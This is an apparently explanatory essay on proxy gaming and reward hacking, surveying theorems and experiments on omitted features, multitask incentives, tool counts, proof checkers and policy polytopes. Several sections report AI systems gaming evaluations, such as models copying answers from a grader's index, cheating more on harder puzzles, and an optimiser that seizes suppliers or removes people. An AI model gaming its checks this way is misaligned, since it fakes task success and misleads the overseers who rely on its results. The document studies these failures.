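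Combining the two remedies leads to the best state, provided the assumptions behind both hold at once. At each check, people choose a proxy made up of the most and the least sensitive features, and the system holds all the others constant. Resources then move from where they do least good to where they do most, until no such transfer can improve the goal.

Every remedy that uses sensitivity requires knowing the goal and the cost of every feature, but proxies exist because people can't measure the goal. One conference reviewer objected that anyone who knew the goal well enough to calculate sensitivities could use it as the reward. Neth makes much the same criticism, and adds that using several proxies doesn't solve the problem if they all miss the same feature.

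Neth's own suggestion, "chill optimization", requires less knowledge, because people need to know only whether the goal is rising or falling. They build the best proxy they can, let the system optimise it, and stop when things start to get worse. Then they look for a better proxy and begin again. If happiness rises from (3, 3) and uses up the spare resources first, they would stop at a total of about 6.58. It may be hard to tell whether the goal is rising or falling if the damage takes years to appear or if a natural disaster lowers the goal at the same time. The method also fails if the system resists being switched off, and it isn't guaranteed to reach the best state.

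### What the result depends on

Proxy gaming of this kind requires an omitted feature that matters, competition for resources and enough optimisation. It doesn't require a high-dimensional goal, because two features are enough for both theorems and for both of Neth's conditions.

A proxy that includes every feature can do the same harm if it gives one too little weight. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that increase with every goal feature but trade the features off at the wrong rates. Optimizing such a proxy always leads to the frontier, the set of states in which no feature can rise unless another falls. They prove that if the range of feasible outcomes is limited, some proxy of this kind leads to the worst point on the frontier.

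In Neth's example, the worst points on the frontier are the two corners, where one feature is zero and the total is 4.25. The proxy 20x + y leads to the corner with no beauty, just as x alone does, even though it includes both features. The proxy 2x + y, a milder error, leads to about 3.74 units of happiness and 2.74 of beauty. The total is 6.47, only 0.17 below the best. Cross and colleagues stress that they have proved only that very harmful proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

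Features compete for resources because the argument assumes that increasing any feature uses up some of a limited resource. One of the reviewers remarked that assumptions of this type "are doing a lot of work", and the result can change if an omitted feature also helps to raise the measured one. Suppose an employer measures output x and leaves out the workers' rest y. Time is limited, so x + y can be at most 5, and tired workers produce less, so x can be at most 2 + y/2. Output is highest at x = 3 and y = 2. Rest stays above zero although the proxy omits it, because cutting it further would reduce output. But the employer has no reason to provide more rest than that, even if the workers' health requires it.

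The amount of optimisation matters because both theorems concern the end of the process. From (3, 3), happiness can rise to 4 without any overall loss, since (4, 2) also has a total of 6. Raising it further to 4.25 lowers the total by 1.75, so all of the net harm comes from the last 20% of the increase in the proxy. As Neth acknowledges, the theorems don't show how soon the harm starts. Outside events might also keep an omitted feature from reaching its lower bound, although it would be unwise to count on this.

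*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* argues that a proxy that rewards an ordinary target instead of a maximum isn't safe in an uncertain world. Without uncertainty, a system that starts at (3, 3) has nothing to change if the best score goes to a happiness of exactly 3. The paper's example with uncertainty is an AI that should make 15 widgets and receives a score of −(v − 15)², where v is the number it makes. The expected score is minus the variance of v, minus the squared distance between the average of v and 15. Even if production averages exactly 15, the AI can raise its expected score by making production steadier. It could build excess capacity or take control of its suppliers, and in the extreme case remove people who might get in the way.

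## Whether the number of omitted features matters

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems apply to every incomplete proxy, whether it omits one feature or a thousand, so they can't show whether omitting more features does more harm. Two easily confused numbers could matter: how many features the proxy omits, and its coverage, which is the share of features it includes.

### One example at three sizes

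Neth's two-feature example of happiness and beauty extends to more features. Suppose the goal is the sum of n features, none of which can be negative. A feature with value x uses 2ˣ units of resources, and the budget is 10n, which matches the original budget of 20 when n = 2. The best plan treats all the features alike, so each uses 10 units and reaches log₂ 10, or about 3.32.

Now let the proxy be the sum of k of the features. Maximising it sends the others to zero, where each still uses one unit because 2⁰ = 1. That leaves 9n + k units for the features in the proxy, and each of them reaches log₂(1 + 9n/k). If c is the coverage, k/n, then the share of the best total that people end up with is

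c · log₂(1 + 9/c) / log₂ 10.

The number of features has dropped out of the formula, and only the coverage remains.

| Number of features | Proxy includes one | Proxy includes half | Proxy includes all but one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 10 | 20% | 64% | 94% |
| 100 | 3% | 64% | 99% |

A proxy that omits 50 of 100 features achieves at least as large a share of the best total as one that omits one of two. In absolute terms, the number of omitted features does matter. At half coverage, the shortfall is about 2.4 with two features and about 120 with a hundred. Across the table, the shortfall is between 2 and 3.3 units per omitted feature.

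Coverage can also determine whether people end up better off than they started. If every feature starts at 3, omitting one of two features lowers the total from 6 to 4.25, but omitting one of ten raises it from 30 to 31.1. The total breaks even at about 85% coverage.

All of this assumes that the features add up, so that a gain in one can make up for a loss in another. If the goal instead equals the lowest feature, optimizing a proxy that includes 99 of 100 features sends the goal to zero, because the omitted feature falls to zero.

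### Paying for what can be measured

In the best-known economic model of omitted tasks, the omitted task is indispensable. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. The contractor can divide working hours freely between speed and care, finds an hour of each equally hard, and will work up to a certain number of hours without a bonus. If the contractor spends no time on care, the job is worth nothing to the homeowner.

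Holmstrom and Milgrom consider contracts that pay a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to the measure, and prove that the best such contract sets the bonus to zero, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. With any bonus for punctuality, however small, an hour spent on speed pays better than an hour spent on care, so the contractor spends every hour on speed. A penalty for punctuality would shift all the hours to care, but the contractor would work fewer hours. With only a fixed wage, the contractor has no reason to prefer either task and is willing to follow the homeowner's instructions.

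Their other main example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not higher-order thinking. If we leave out risk, the best bonus for basic skills is

B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on thinking. The fraction, which comes from the teacher's personal costs of effort, is how much effort the teacher takes away from thinking for each extra unit spent on basic skills. It has the same role as the coupling β in the factory on the river. If the two kinds of effort are equally valuable and the fraction is 0.5, the best bonus is half of B₁. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, the fraction is negative, and the best bonus is higher than basic skills alone would justify.

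The number of unmeasured tasks matters less than one might expect. Suppose the teacher works exactly 40 hours a week. An extra hour of test preparation then takes one hour from everything else, whether that is one task or thirty, and the harm depends on how valuable the lost hour of work would have been.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite some indirect evidence for their theory. In the electronic components industry, the difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own salespeople instead of using independent agents, who work on commission. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while the managers of almost identical company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit bonus. The theory also suggests a remedy that requires no new measurements: put the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into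 another, so that a bonus in the first job can't draw effort away from the second.

### Do more tools mean more gaming?

In applying the multitask model to AI, Wang and Huang add a claim about numbers. They start from five axioms:

1. The quality of a piece of work has N dimensions, where N is at least two.
2. The evaluation covers only K of them, and K is less than N.
3. The system's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
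4. The system has a limited amount of effort to divide among the dimensions.
5. A system with T tools has at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions of quality, where α is the share of tool pairs that interact in a meaningful way.

The system behaves as if it maximised a weighted sum of the dimensions. A covered dimension has weight λr + (1 − λ)w, where w is the designer's weight and r is the evaluator's. An omitted dimension has weight (1 − λ)w. Here λ, which lies strictly between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to a goal absorbed in training. The distortion index divides each weight by w, so every omitted dimension has the same index, 1 − λ, which is the lowest of any dimension. Wang and Huang prove that the system puts too little effort into omitted dimensions and falls short of the best result, which they present as an instance of Holmstrom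 and Milgrom's theorem.

Wang and Huang's new claim is that as a system gains tools, "hacking severity increases structurally and without bound". Connecting one more tool takes a roughly fixed amount of work, but testing it with all the existing tools takes more work each time. If every pair of tools interacts, ten tools produce at least 55 dimensions of quality and a hundred produce at least 5,050. If the evaluation covers three dimensions per tool, it covers at most 55% of the dimensions with ten tools and 6% with a hundred.

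The fifth axiom implies that coverage falls as long as spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. It doesn't follow that severity grows. In the last step of the proof, Wang and Huang cite their earlier theorem for the claim that distortion increases as coverage falls, but that theorem shows only that incomplete coverage causes some distortion.

A simple case shows that the loss can shrink as coverage falls. Suppose the quality of each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it, the designer gives every dimension a weight of 1, the evaluator does the same for those it covers, and λ is 0.5. The system then gives covered dimensions a weight of 1 and omitted ones a weight of 0.5. With square roots, the effort on each dimension is proportional to the square of its weight, so an omitted dimension receives a quarter as much effort as a covered one.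 The system achieves the following share of the best possible value:

(1 + c) / √(1 + 3c).

This is never below 94%. It is lowest when the evaluation covers a third of the dimensions, and it rises back to 100% as coverage falls towards zero. The loss comes from the imbalance between covered and omitted dimensions. When the evaluation covers very few dimensions, the system can't divert much effort to them, and it divides the remaining effort evenly among the others, as the designer would.

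The result is very different if the system optimizes almost entirely for the evaluation. As λ approaches 1, the share approaches √c, which falls to zero as c does. A large loss is also possible at λ = 0.5 if the evaluator puts more weight on each covered dimension as coverage shrinks. The last column of the table assumes that the evaluator always divides a total weight of N equally among the dimensions it covers.

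| Tools | Dimensions | Coverage | Share of best value, λ = 0.5 | Share, λ close to 1 | Share, λ = 0.5, concentrated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 55% | 95% | 74% | 91% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 6% | 98% | 24% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 0.6% | 99.7% | 8% | 15% |

The number of tools and the coverage are the same in all three cases, so the outcome depends on how strongly the evaluation pulls effort towards the dimensions it covers. Even in absolute units, the loss in the first case grows only towards a ceiling if total effort stays fixed. Wang and Huang's warning may well be right for systems that have learned through training to pursue reward above all, but the number of tools isn't enough to establish it.

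Wang and Huang also consider the objection that one reward model could judge a whole piece of work, including all the interactions between tools. Their reply uses K in a different sense from their formula for the weights. In the formula, K is the number of dimensions that affect the reward, and coverage depends on that number. The reply instead counts the scores that the evaluator reports, so a single score means K = 1 however much information goes into it. Wang and Huang conclude that the system can improve in only one direction. But the designer's goal in their model is also a single weighted sum, with a single direction of improvement. A score that weighted all 5,050 dimensions exactly as the designer does would still have K = 1 by this count, and maximising it would produce the best possible result.

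### Evidence from longer and harder tasks

Wang and Huang propose testing their claim by giving the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring the quality of its work on dimensions that the evaluation leaves out. Nobody appears to have done this yet. Nadaf (2026) implements the distortion index in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, and suggests a related experiment as future work. Researchers would leave one aspect of quality out of a reward model's evaluation, calculate the index, train a system on the reward model, and see whether the aspect with the worst index is the one that deteriorates.

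The closest experiment so far varied the length of the task and kept the tools fixed. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 language models chains of one to seven steps, with each step using the results of earlier ones, and counted how often the models took illegitimate shortcuts. One model was supposed to search a large log file but found the grader's index and copied the answers from it.

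Shortcuts were rare in chains of one or two steps and somewhat more common in chains of three or four. They increased sharply at five steps, then levelled off or declined slightly. If interactions between pairs of steps were responsible, the rate should have kept rising, because the number of pairs grows from 10 at five steps to 21 at seven. Thaman attributes the increase to the fifth step being the first one that the grader checks against data the model can't see, so the model can't confirm its answer. The evidence is limited because each model attempted only five chains of each length, and because counting shortcuts doesn't measure quality on omitted dimensions.

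Difficulty also affects how often models take shortcuts. In the harder versions of Thaman's tasks, an honest solution typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12, while the available shortcuts stayed the same. All 13 models took more shortcuts in these versions, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found a similar pattern in three puzzle games with deliberate loopholes. The experimenters made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses and the Tower of Hanoi harder by adding disks, and most models cheated more often as the difficulty rose. A hard Wordle game has the same goal as an easy one, so extra goal features can't explain the increase.

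Thaman also tightened the evaluation without removing any tools, for example by hiding the grader's files and verifying each step. The average rate of shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed about as many tasks as before.

### What counts as one feature

Any claim about the number of features needs a rule for counting them. Wang and Huang accept that N depends on how the analyst divides quality into features, and reply that their results hold for any division in which K is less than N. This is true of their distortion theorem, which requires only that the evaluation omit at least one feature. But their reply doesn't help much with coverage, which changes when quality is divided differently.

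The coding agent's tests cover three of 12 goal features, or 25%. Splitting security into 20 features, all of which the tests omit, lowers the coverage to just under 10%. Combining the nine original omitted features into one called "maintainability" raises it to 75%, but the agent writes the same code in all three cases.

Weighting the features solves part of the problem. If the twenty security features split the weight that security had before, the tests still cover the same fraction of the total weight. But the weights don't account for correlations between features. Suppose a hundred tools all exchange data in one format. They form 4,950 pairs, but a single check of the format could catch many of the errors that any pair might produce. Wang and Huang's fifth axiom requires only that the quality of the individual tools doesn't fully determine the quality of each interaction. The interactions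 could satisfy this and still be almost perfectly correlated in quality. Wang and Huang note that effort on a covered dimension can improve a correlated omitted one. This reduces the distortion, although they expect some to remain unless the correlation is perfect.

A better count would include only features that can vary independently. In the linear chain from parameters to outcomes, this is the rank of the matrix M. Rank is a crude measure, however, because even a tiny independent movement counts as a whole extra direction. A graded alternative is the participation ratio, a statistic that estimates how many independent quantities a set of correlated ones amounts to. For n features that vary equally, with the same correlation ρ between every pair, it is

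n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²).

Twenty security features with a correlation of 0.9 count as about 1.2 features. At a correlation of 0.5 they count as about 3.5, and with no correlation they count as 20.

The correlations have to describe what the system could do, not just what happened in the past. In the past, code that passed its tests may usually have been readable because careful programmers wrote it. A system that tries anything that might pass the tests can write unreadable code that passes, and then readability becomes an independent feature that the tests omit. The same list of goal features may therefore contain more independent ones for a capable system than for a weak one. Proxy gaming depends mostly on whether the system can let an omitted feature fall without lowering the proxy.

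### Proofs that a machine can check

Wang and Huang mention formal verification as a possible exception to their argument, because its evaluation may cover every dimension. Mathematics is the clearest example. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and a small program at its core, the kernel, accepts or rejects each one.

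Finding a formal proof with AI is extremely high-dimensional by most of the other counts. The number of possible proofs is astronomical, the network that searches through them may have billions of parameters, and the proof checker's kernel outputs only a yes or no. But if the kernel works correctly, it will never accept an invalid proof, however long the search continues.

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, and it was written as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. Volunteers did this without having to read all 17 million lines, by confirming that the code compiled, that several independent checkers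 accepted it, and that the theorem it proved was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics.

Checking the statement is necessary because the kernel confirms only that a proof establishes the theorem written in the code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) therefore recommends extra tests when AI has generated the code. A passage from the post, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), concerns 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, so this was not deception, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily have concluded that the main theorem had been verified.

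A system could also game the kernel by exploiting a bug. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and that some people worried a system might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an AI system try this without being asked, but wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

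Mathematicians want a proof to be short and readable as well as valid. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, released a much shorter version of the original proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that it proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. The original is more than 200 times as long, and the checkers gave both the same verdict. Sernau also released an edition for human readers, which has about 300,000 lines. The shortest version is therefore not the most readable, and the checkers' verdict doesn't depend on length or readability.

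Sernau's team had to rewrite the original proof to shorten it substantially, because deleting the unused code would have cut at most about 8% (Jay, 2026, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*). However, the original length is weak evidence that optimisation makes proofs longer, because Alpöge admitted to "yoloing a lot", or taking little care, and guessed that most of the proof was unnecessary (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

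Explaining the proof is harder than shortening it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's reaction to the proof, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models, but its central argument still rests on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. Before the proof appeared, Terence Tao had argued in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that mathematicians should give less credit for producing proofs and more for explaining and refining them. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that Tao also warned that pursuing achievements that benchmarks can score may make the goals of mathematics diverge from one another.

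How much of the goal a proof checker covers therefore depends on who is judging. Hales values mathematics above all for its consistency and reliability, and a sound checker covers almost all of that. The same checker, applied to the same proof, covers much less for mathematicians who mainly want to know why the primes behave as they do.

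## The size of the state space

In reinforcement learning, "high-dimensional" very often means having many states. States do not appear in the theorems about omitted features or in the multitask models. Karwowski and colleagues worked out where the number of states enters the theory and tested whether having more of them makes proxy gaming worse.

### Policies as points

A policy has one visit count for each combination of a state and an action, and these counts are the coordinates of a point. The points for all policies fill a polytope, which is a flat-sided shape, like a cube or a pyramid, in any number of dimensions. Its corners are policies that never choose at random. The return is a weighted sum of the visit counts, so a reward is a direction in the same space, and the return rises at a constant rate as the policy's point moves in that direction.

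If |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions, the polytope has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. We subtract 1 because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the last one follows from the others. The household thermostat, with 82 states and two actions, has an 82-dimensional polytope with up to 2⁸² corners, or about five trillion trillion.

A point lies on one of the flat sides when the policy never takes some action in some state. An action's frequency can't fall below zero, so no policy corresponds to a point beyond that side.

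Karwowski and colleagues use these walls to explain why the true return so often rises and then falls. Suppose training always moves the point in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest, which they expect most training methods to do approximately. In the interior, the true return also rises if the angle between proxy and goal is less than 90 degrees. When the point hits a wall, it can only follow the part of the proxy's direction that runs along the wall, which may lead away from the goal. This can happen at the first wall only if the proxy's direction is closer to the wall's perpendicular than to the goal's direction, so a small angle between proxy and goal gives some protection. The point may hit many more walls, each of which changes its direction, and the proxy return never rises faster after a turn than before it.

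### An example with two states

The smallest example has two states and two actions, so the polytope is a quadrilateral. We can call the actions "stay" and "move". "Stay" keeps the system in its current state with probability 0.9. "Move" takes it from the first state to the second with probability 0.5, and from the second to the first with probability 0.8. The system is equally likely to start in either state, and γ is 0.9. One of the two proxies is halfway between the goal and the other proxy.

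| State and action | Goal | Near proxy | Far proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state, stay | 0.170 | 0.248 | 0.325 |
| First state, move | 0.228 | 0.196 | 0.165 |
| Second state, stay | 0.538 | 0.467 | 0.396 |
| Second state, move | 0.064 | 0.089 | 0.114 |

The goal gives the most reward for staying in the second state, so the best policy is to leave the first state and stay in the second. This policy has a true return of 4.70. The far proxy gives too much reward for staying in the first state.

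These numbers are enough to work out the route of steepest ascent. The near proxy is about 16 degrees from the goal, and the far one about 40. A policy that picks its actions at random has a true return of 2.41. Training on the far proxy first raises this to 3.70. At that point the policy never leaves the second state, and it has reached a wall. The only remaining way to raise the proxy is to stay more often in the first state as well, so the point slides to the corner where the policy always stays. This raises the proxy return by 0.02 but lowers the true return by 0.16, to 3.54.

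Training on the near proxy leads to the same wall, at a true return of 4.10, but the point then turns the other way and ends at the best policy. Karwowski and colleagues trained policies by a slightly different method and also found a drop with the far proxy. (Their main text swaps the two proxies when it compares the angles, but their reward tables show which is farther from the goal.)

They also derive a stopping rule for designers who know that the angle between proxy and goal is at most θ. The rule stops training when the proxy return, per unit of distance travelled, rises at less than sin θ times its initial rate, because beyond that point at least one possible goal within the angle θ would be getting worse. On the wall, the far proxy rises at 11% of its initial rate, which is below its threshold of 64% (sin 40°), so the rule stops training at the peak of 3.70. The near proxy still rises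 at 31% of its initial rate, which is above its threshold of about 27% (sin 16°), so training continues to the best policy.

The rule prevented every drop in the larger experiments, but it usually stopped too early, losing between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. It also becomes harder to apply as the number of states grows, because it requires calculating or estimating the visit counts.

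### Random environments of different sizes

The polytope has at most one wall for each state-action pair. Optimization can turn away from the goal at each wall, so we might expect more proxy gaming when there are more states.

To find out how common the drop is, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small artificial environments: grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff, branching trees, and environments of 2 to 512 states with random links between them. In each environment they drew two random rewards, used the first as the goal, and blended it with the second in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then increased the optimisation pressure step by step and recorded the true return. Of 30,400 data points, 19.3% showed a drop from a peak. This figure depends on the mix of environments and angles they chose, so it isn't an estimate of how often real systems game their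 proxies.

Many properties varied at once in that collection, so further experiments changed one at a time to isolate its effect, starting from randomly linked environments with 8 to 64 states.

The number of states had no significant effect on the size of the drop. The correlation was about −0.01 in each of two runs, with p-values of 0.41 and 0.26. The second run is more informative because it included larger state spaces. Its 95% confidence interval for the effect of a hundred extra states runs from −0.0008 to +0.0002, and the average drop was about 0.02. This nearly rules out, in environments of this kind, a steady increase in the drop large enough to matter.

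The angle between proxy and goal had a correlation of 0.29 with the drop, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. The number of states accounts for roughly 0.01%. Planning further ahead also made drops slightly larger, and the number of actions had a weak but statistically significant correlation. Because the drop neither worsened nor disappeared with more states, Karwowski and colleagues cautiously conclude that the problem will still need solving in larger and more realistic environments.

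This result may not carry over to real systems, because the environments in the test of state numbers have very little structure. Each action leads to a random mixture of all the states, and in a large environment these mixtures are much alike. With 512 states, the average value of the states that an action leads to typically differs from the overall average by only about 4% of the spread between states. There are also no remote states that only a long search would reach. Adding states may therefore mostly repeat the same small problem, like the identical production lines in the factory on the river.

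The errors in the proxies are also unusually mild. Every reward comes from a limited range, and the second random reward disturbs the whole environment evenly, so no proxy is almost perfect but badly wrong in a few places. The experiments are good evidence that a large number of states doesn't cause proxy gaming by itself, but they can't show that a large state space with a few hidden loopholes is as safe as a small one.

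### Are large rewards nearly at right angles?

More states could still do harm indirectly by increasing the angle between proxy and goal. The behaviour of random directions, discussed earlier in connection with performance pay, seems to suggest that they do. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, so with 10,000 dimensions it is about 0.01, and the directions are almost at right angles. Karwowski and colleagues rely on this fact in their experiments to produce a wide range of angles, by blending a goal with a reward nearly at right angles to it.

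Since designers don't pick proxies at random, suppose instead that the proxy equals the goal plus an error in each coordinate, and that the errors are independent of the goal and typically half as large. The errors hardly change the overlap between the two, because they are as likely to reduce it as to increase it. They multiply the squared length of the proxy by 1 + 0.5² = 1.25. The cosine is then

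1 / √1.25 ≈ 0.89,

which is an angle of about 27 degrees. The number of dimensions has cancelled out.

The last column of the table shows a proxy that is exactly right on a quarter of the coordinates and zero on the rest. If all the coordinates are equally important, the cosine is the square root of the share that the proxy includes, so it again doesn't depend on the total number of coordinates.

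| Coordinates | Unrelated to the goal | Errors half as large as the goal | Right on a quarter, zero elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.89 | 0.5 |

Near-orthogonality therefore describes unrelated rewards, and it matters for proxies only if proxies get worse as the state space grows. The alignment researcher Alex Turner raised a similar objection in a comment on a blog post by Karwowski and colleagues. Turner argued that their geometry makes proxy gaming look like the general case because random high-dimensional vectors are nearly at right angles, but that choosing rewards uniformly at random is "an extremely dubious assumption!" Turner added that training a language model is probably very different from climbing directly through the space of visit counts.

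### Whether gaming is possible

The angle also explains a much-cited theorem that can look more alarming than it is. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a goal hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the goal.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room adds 1 to the true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair, because the proxy prefers a clean attic to a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth twice as much. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because the kitchen alone is never worth more than a room that the proxy counts.

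A proxy that includes every room can also fail, depending on the rooms' true values. Suppose the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy values each at 1. Any two rooms are worth more than any one, so the proxy never reverses the true order. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, it is worth more than the attic and bedroom together, but the proxy ranks it below them. The robot has the same eight options in every case, so the number of options can't explain why some proxies are hackable and others aren't.

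The safe cases disappear if the robot can choose at random. With the proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom, cleaning the attic with probability one half scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the goal, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the goal. The proxy and the goal therefore rank these two options in opposite orders.

The theorem generalises this. If the set of available policies contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every slight variation of it, then an unhackable proxy must either be trivial, giving every available policy the same return, or equivalent to the goal, ranking all of them in exactly the same order. The same holds if we consider only policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both of these sets contain open sets.

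This is plausible because, unless the proxy and the goal point in exactly the same direction, some small step will raise one and lower the other. In any number of dimensions, the chance that a small random step will do so is the angle between the proxy and the goal divided by 180 degrees. That is 15% at 27 degrees and about 0.6% at one degree. The theorem applies equally to both proxies, and would also apply at a thousandth of a degree.

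Hackability concerns whether gaming is possible, not how much harm it does. Consider a robot that can clean a hundred equally valuable rooms, with a proxy that leaves out two. The proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair, because cleaning one counted room scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the two omitted rooms, but is worth less. Yet if cleaning one room doesn't prevent the robot from cleaning another, a robot that maximises the proxy will clean at least 98 rooms. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Training would hardly ever find some of the policies that make a pair hackable. Their example is that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change.

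Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set of policies is finite, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment, every goal has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. They find this proxy by gradually rotating the goal's direction until two policies of different value become tied, and stopping before any pair switches order. But the possible ties may be limited. In one environment with two states and two actions, there are four deterministic policies, and each ranking of them that a reward can produce allows only one pair to be tied without making all four equal.

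*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this second theorem also requires that the visit counts of the policies not all lie on a single line. On a line, as in the factory with the jammed filter, a proxy can only match the goal's ranking, reverse it or rank all the policies equally. The simplest case is a set of two policies, since two points always lie on a line. The paper calls the correction minor, and it does not affect the theorem about open sets.

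### States that nobody has checked

The number of states provably doesn't matter if the proxy is never wrong by more than ε about any outcome. The outcome with the best proxy score is then within 2ε of the best possible, because at worst the proxy overrates the selected outcome by ε and underrates the best one by ε. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, made this argument in the discussion of the blog post by Karwowski and colleagues.

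*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar result for a system whose reward is correct but whose predictions of what its actions will do are slightly wrong. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each prediction misplaces at most 0.1% of the probability. With γ = 0.9, one policy may have the higher true return while another has the higher predicted return, but the two gaps can't both exceed about 0.09, when the highest possible return is 10. With γ = 0.99, the limit is about 9 out of 100. Looking further ahead makes the problem worse, but the limit doesn't depend on the number of states, and an environment with only two states reaches it.

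Wentworth argued that real proxies don't satisfy the condition, and that Goodhart's law is "about generalization, not approximation". When the British offered a bounty for dead snakes, people began to farm snakes. The number of dead snakes handed in may have been a reasonable measure while people were hunting wild snakes, but it was worthless once they were farming them.

A larger state space gives a proxy more places to fail, even if its accuracy per state stays the same. Suppose the true reward in every state is either 1 or −1. The proxy is correct, except that each state has a one-in-a-million chance of being a loophole, where the true reward is −1 but the proxy gives 10. In a very large state space, the angle between the true and proxy reward vectors is only about 0.6 degrees. With a thousand states, there is a 99.9% chance that no loophole exists. With a billion states, there will be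 about a thousand loopholes, and a system that can reach one and remain there will get the highest possible proxy return and the lowest possible true return.

One author conceded in the same discussion that the angle gives equal weight to every state and action, whereas real policies visit only a few of them. Two rewards can therefore seem close on the states people normally see but be far apart overall.

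*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) counts a reward as a proxy if it correlates with the goal over the states and actions visited by a base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a lower true return than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, the goal is to shorten journeys and the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But the optimised self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation under normal driving provides no evidence about the effect of blocking the ramps.

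They prove that the improvement in the goal is at least

(1/r) · (improvement in the proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)),

where r is the correlation and both improvements are in standard deviations under the base policy. The quantity χ² measures how far the new policy's visit counts have moved from those of the base policy. To calculate it, we divide the new visit count of each state and action by the old one, average these ratios over the new policy's visits, and subtract 1.

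Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the goal must rise by at least 0.63 standard deviations. If χ² is 10, the formula allows the goal to fall by 0.42. If the new policy spends all its time on something that the base policy does once in a thousand steps, χ² is 999, and the formula guarantees an improvement in the goal only if the proxy rises by almost 14 standard deviations. If the new policy does anything the base policy never does, the formula guarantees nothing. The number of states isn't in this formula either, but a larger state space usually contains more states that the base policy rarely or never visits.

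Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments. In each, they trained one policy on the proxy alone and another on the proxy with a penalty on χ². The table gives the median true return across five runs, with the best penalty strength.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
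| Insulin dosing | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The last environment is a small grid, in which a robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato plant look watered. The other four have very large or infinite state spaces. Training on the proxy alone led to a worse result than the base policy in all five, so a small state space does not prevent proxy gaming if the policy can reach the loophole.

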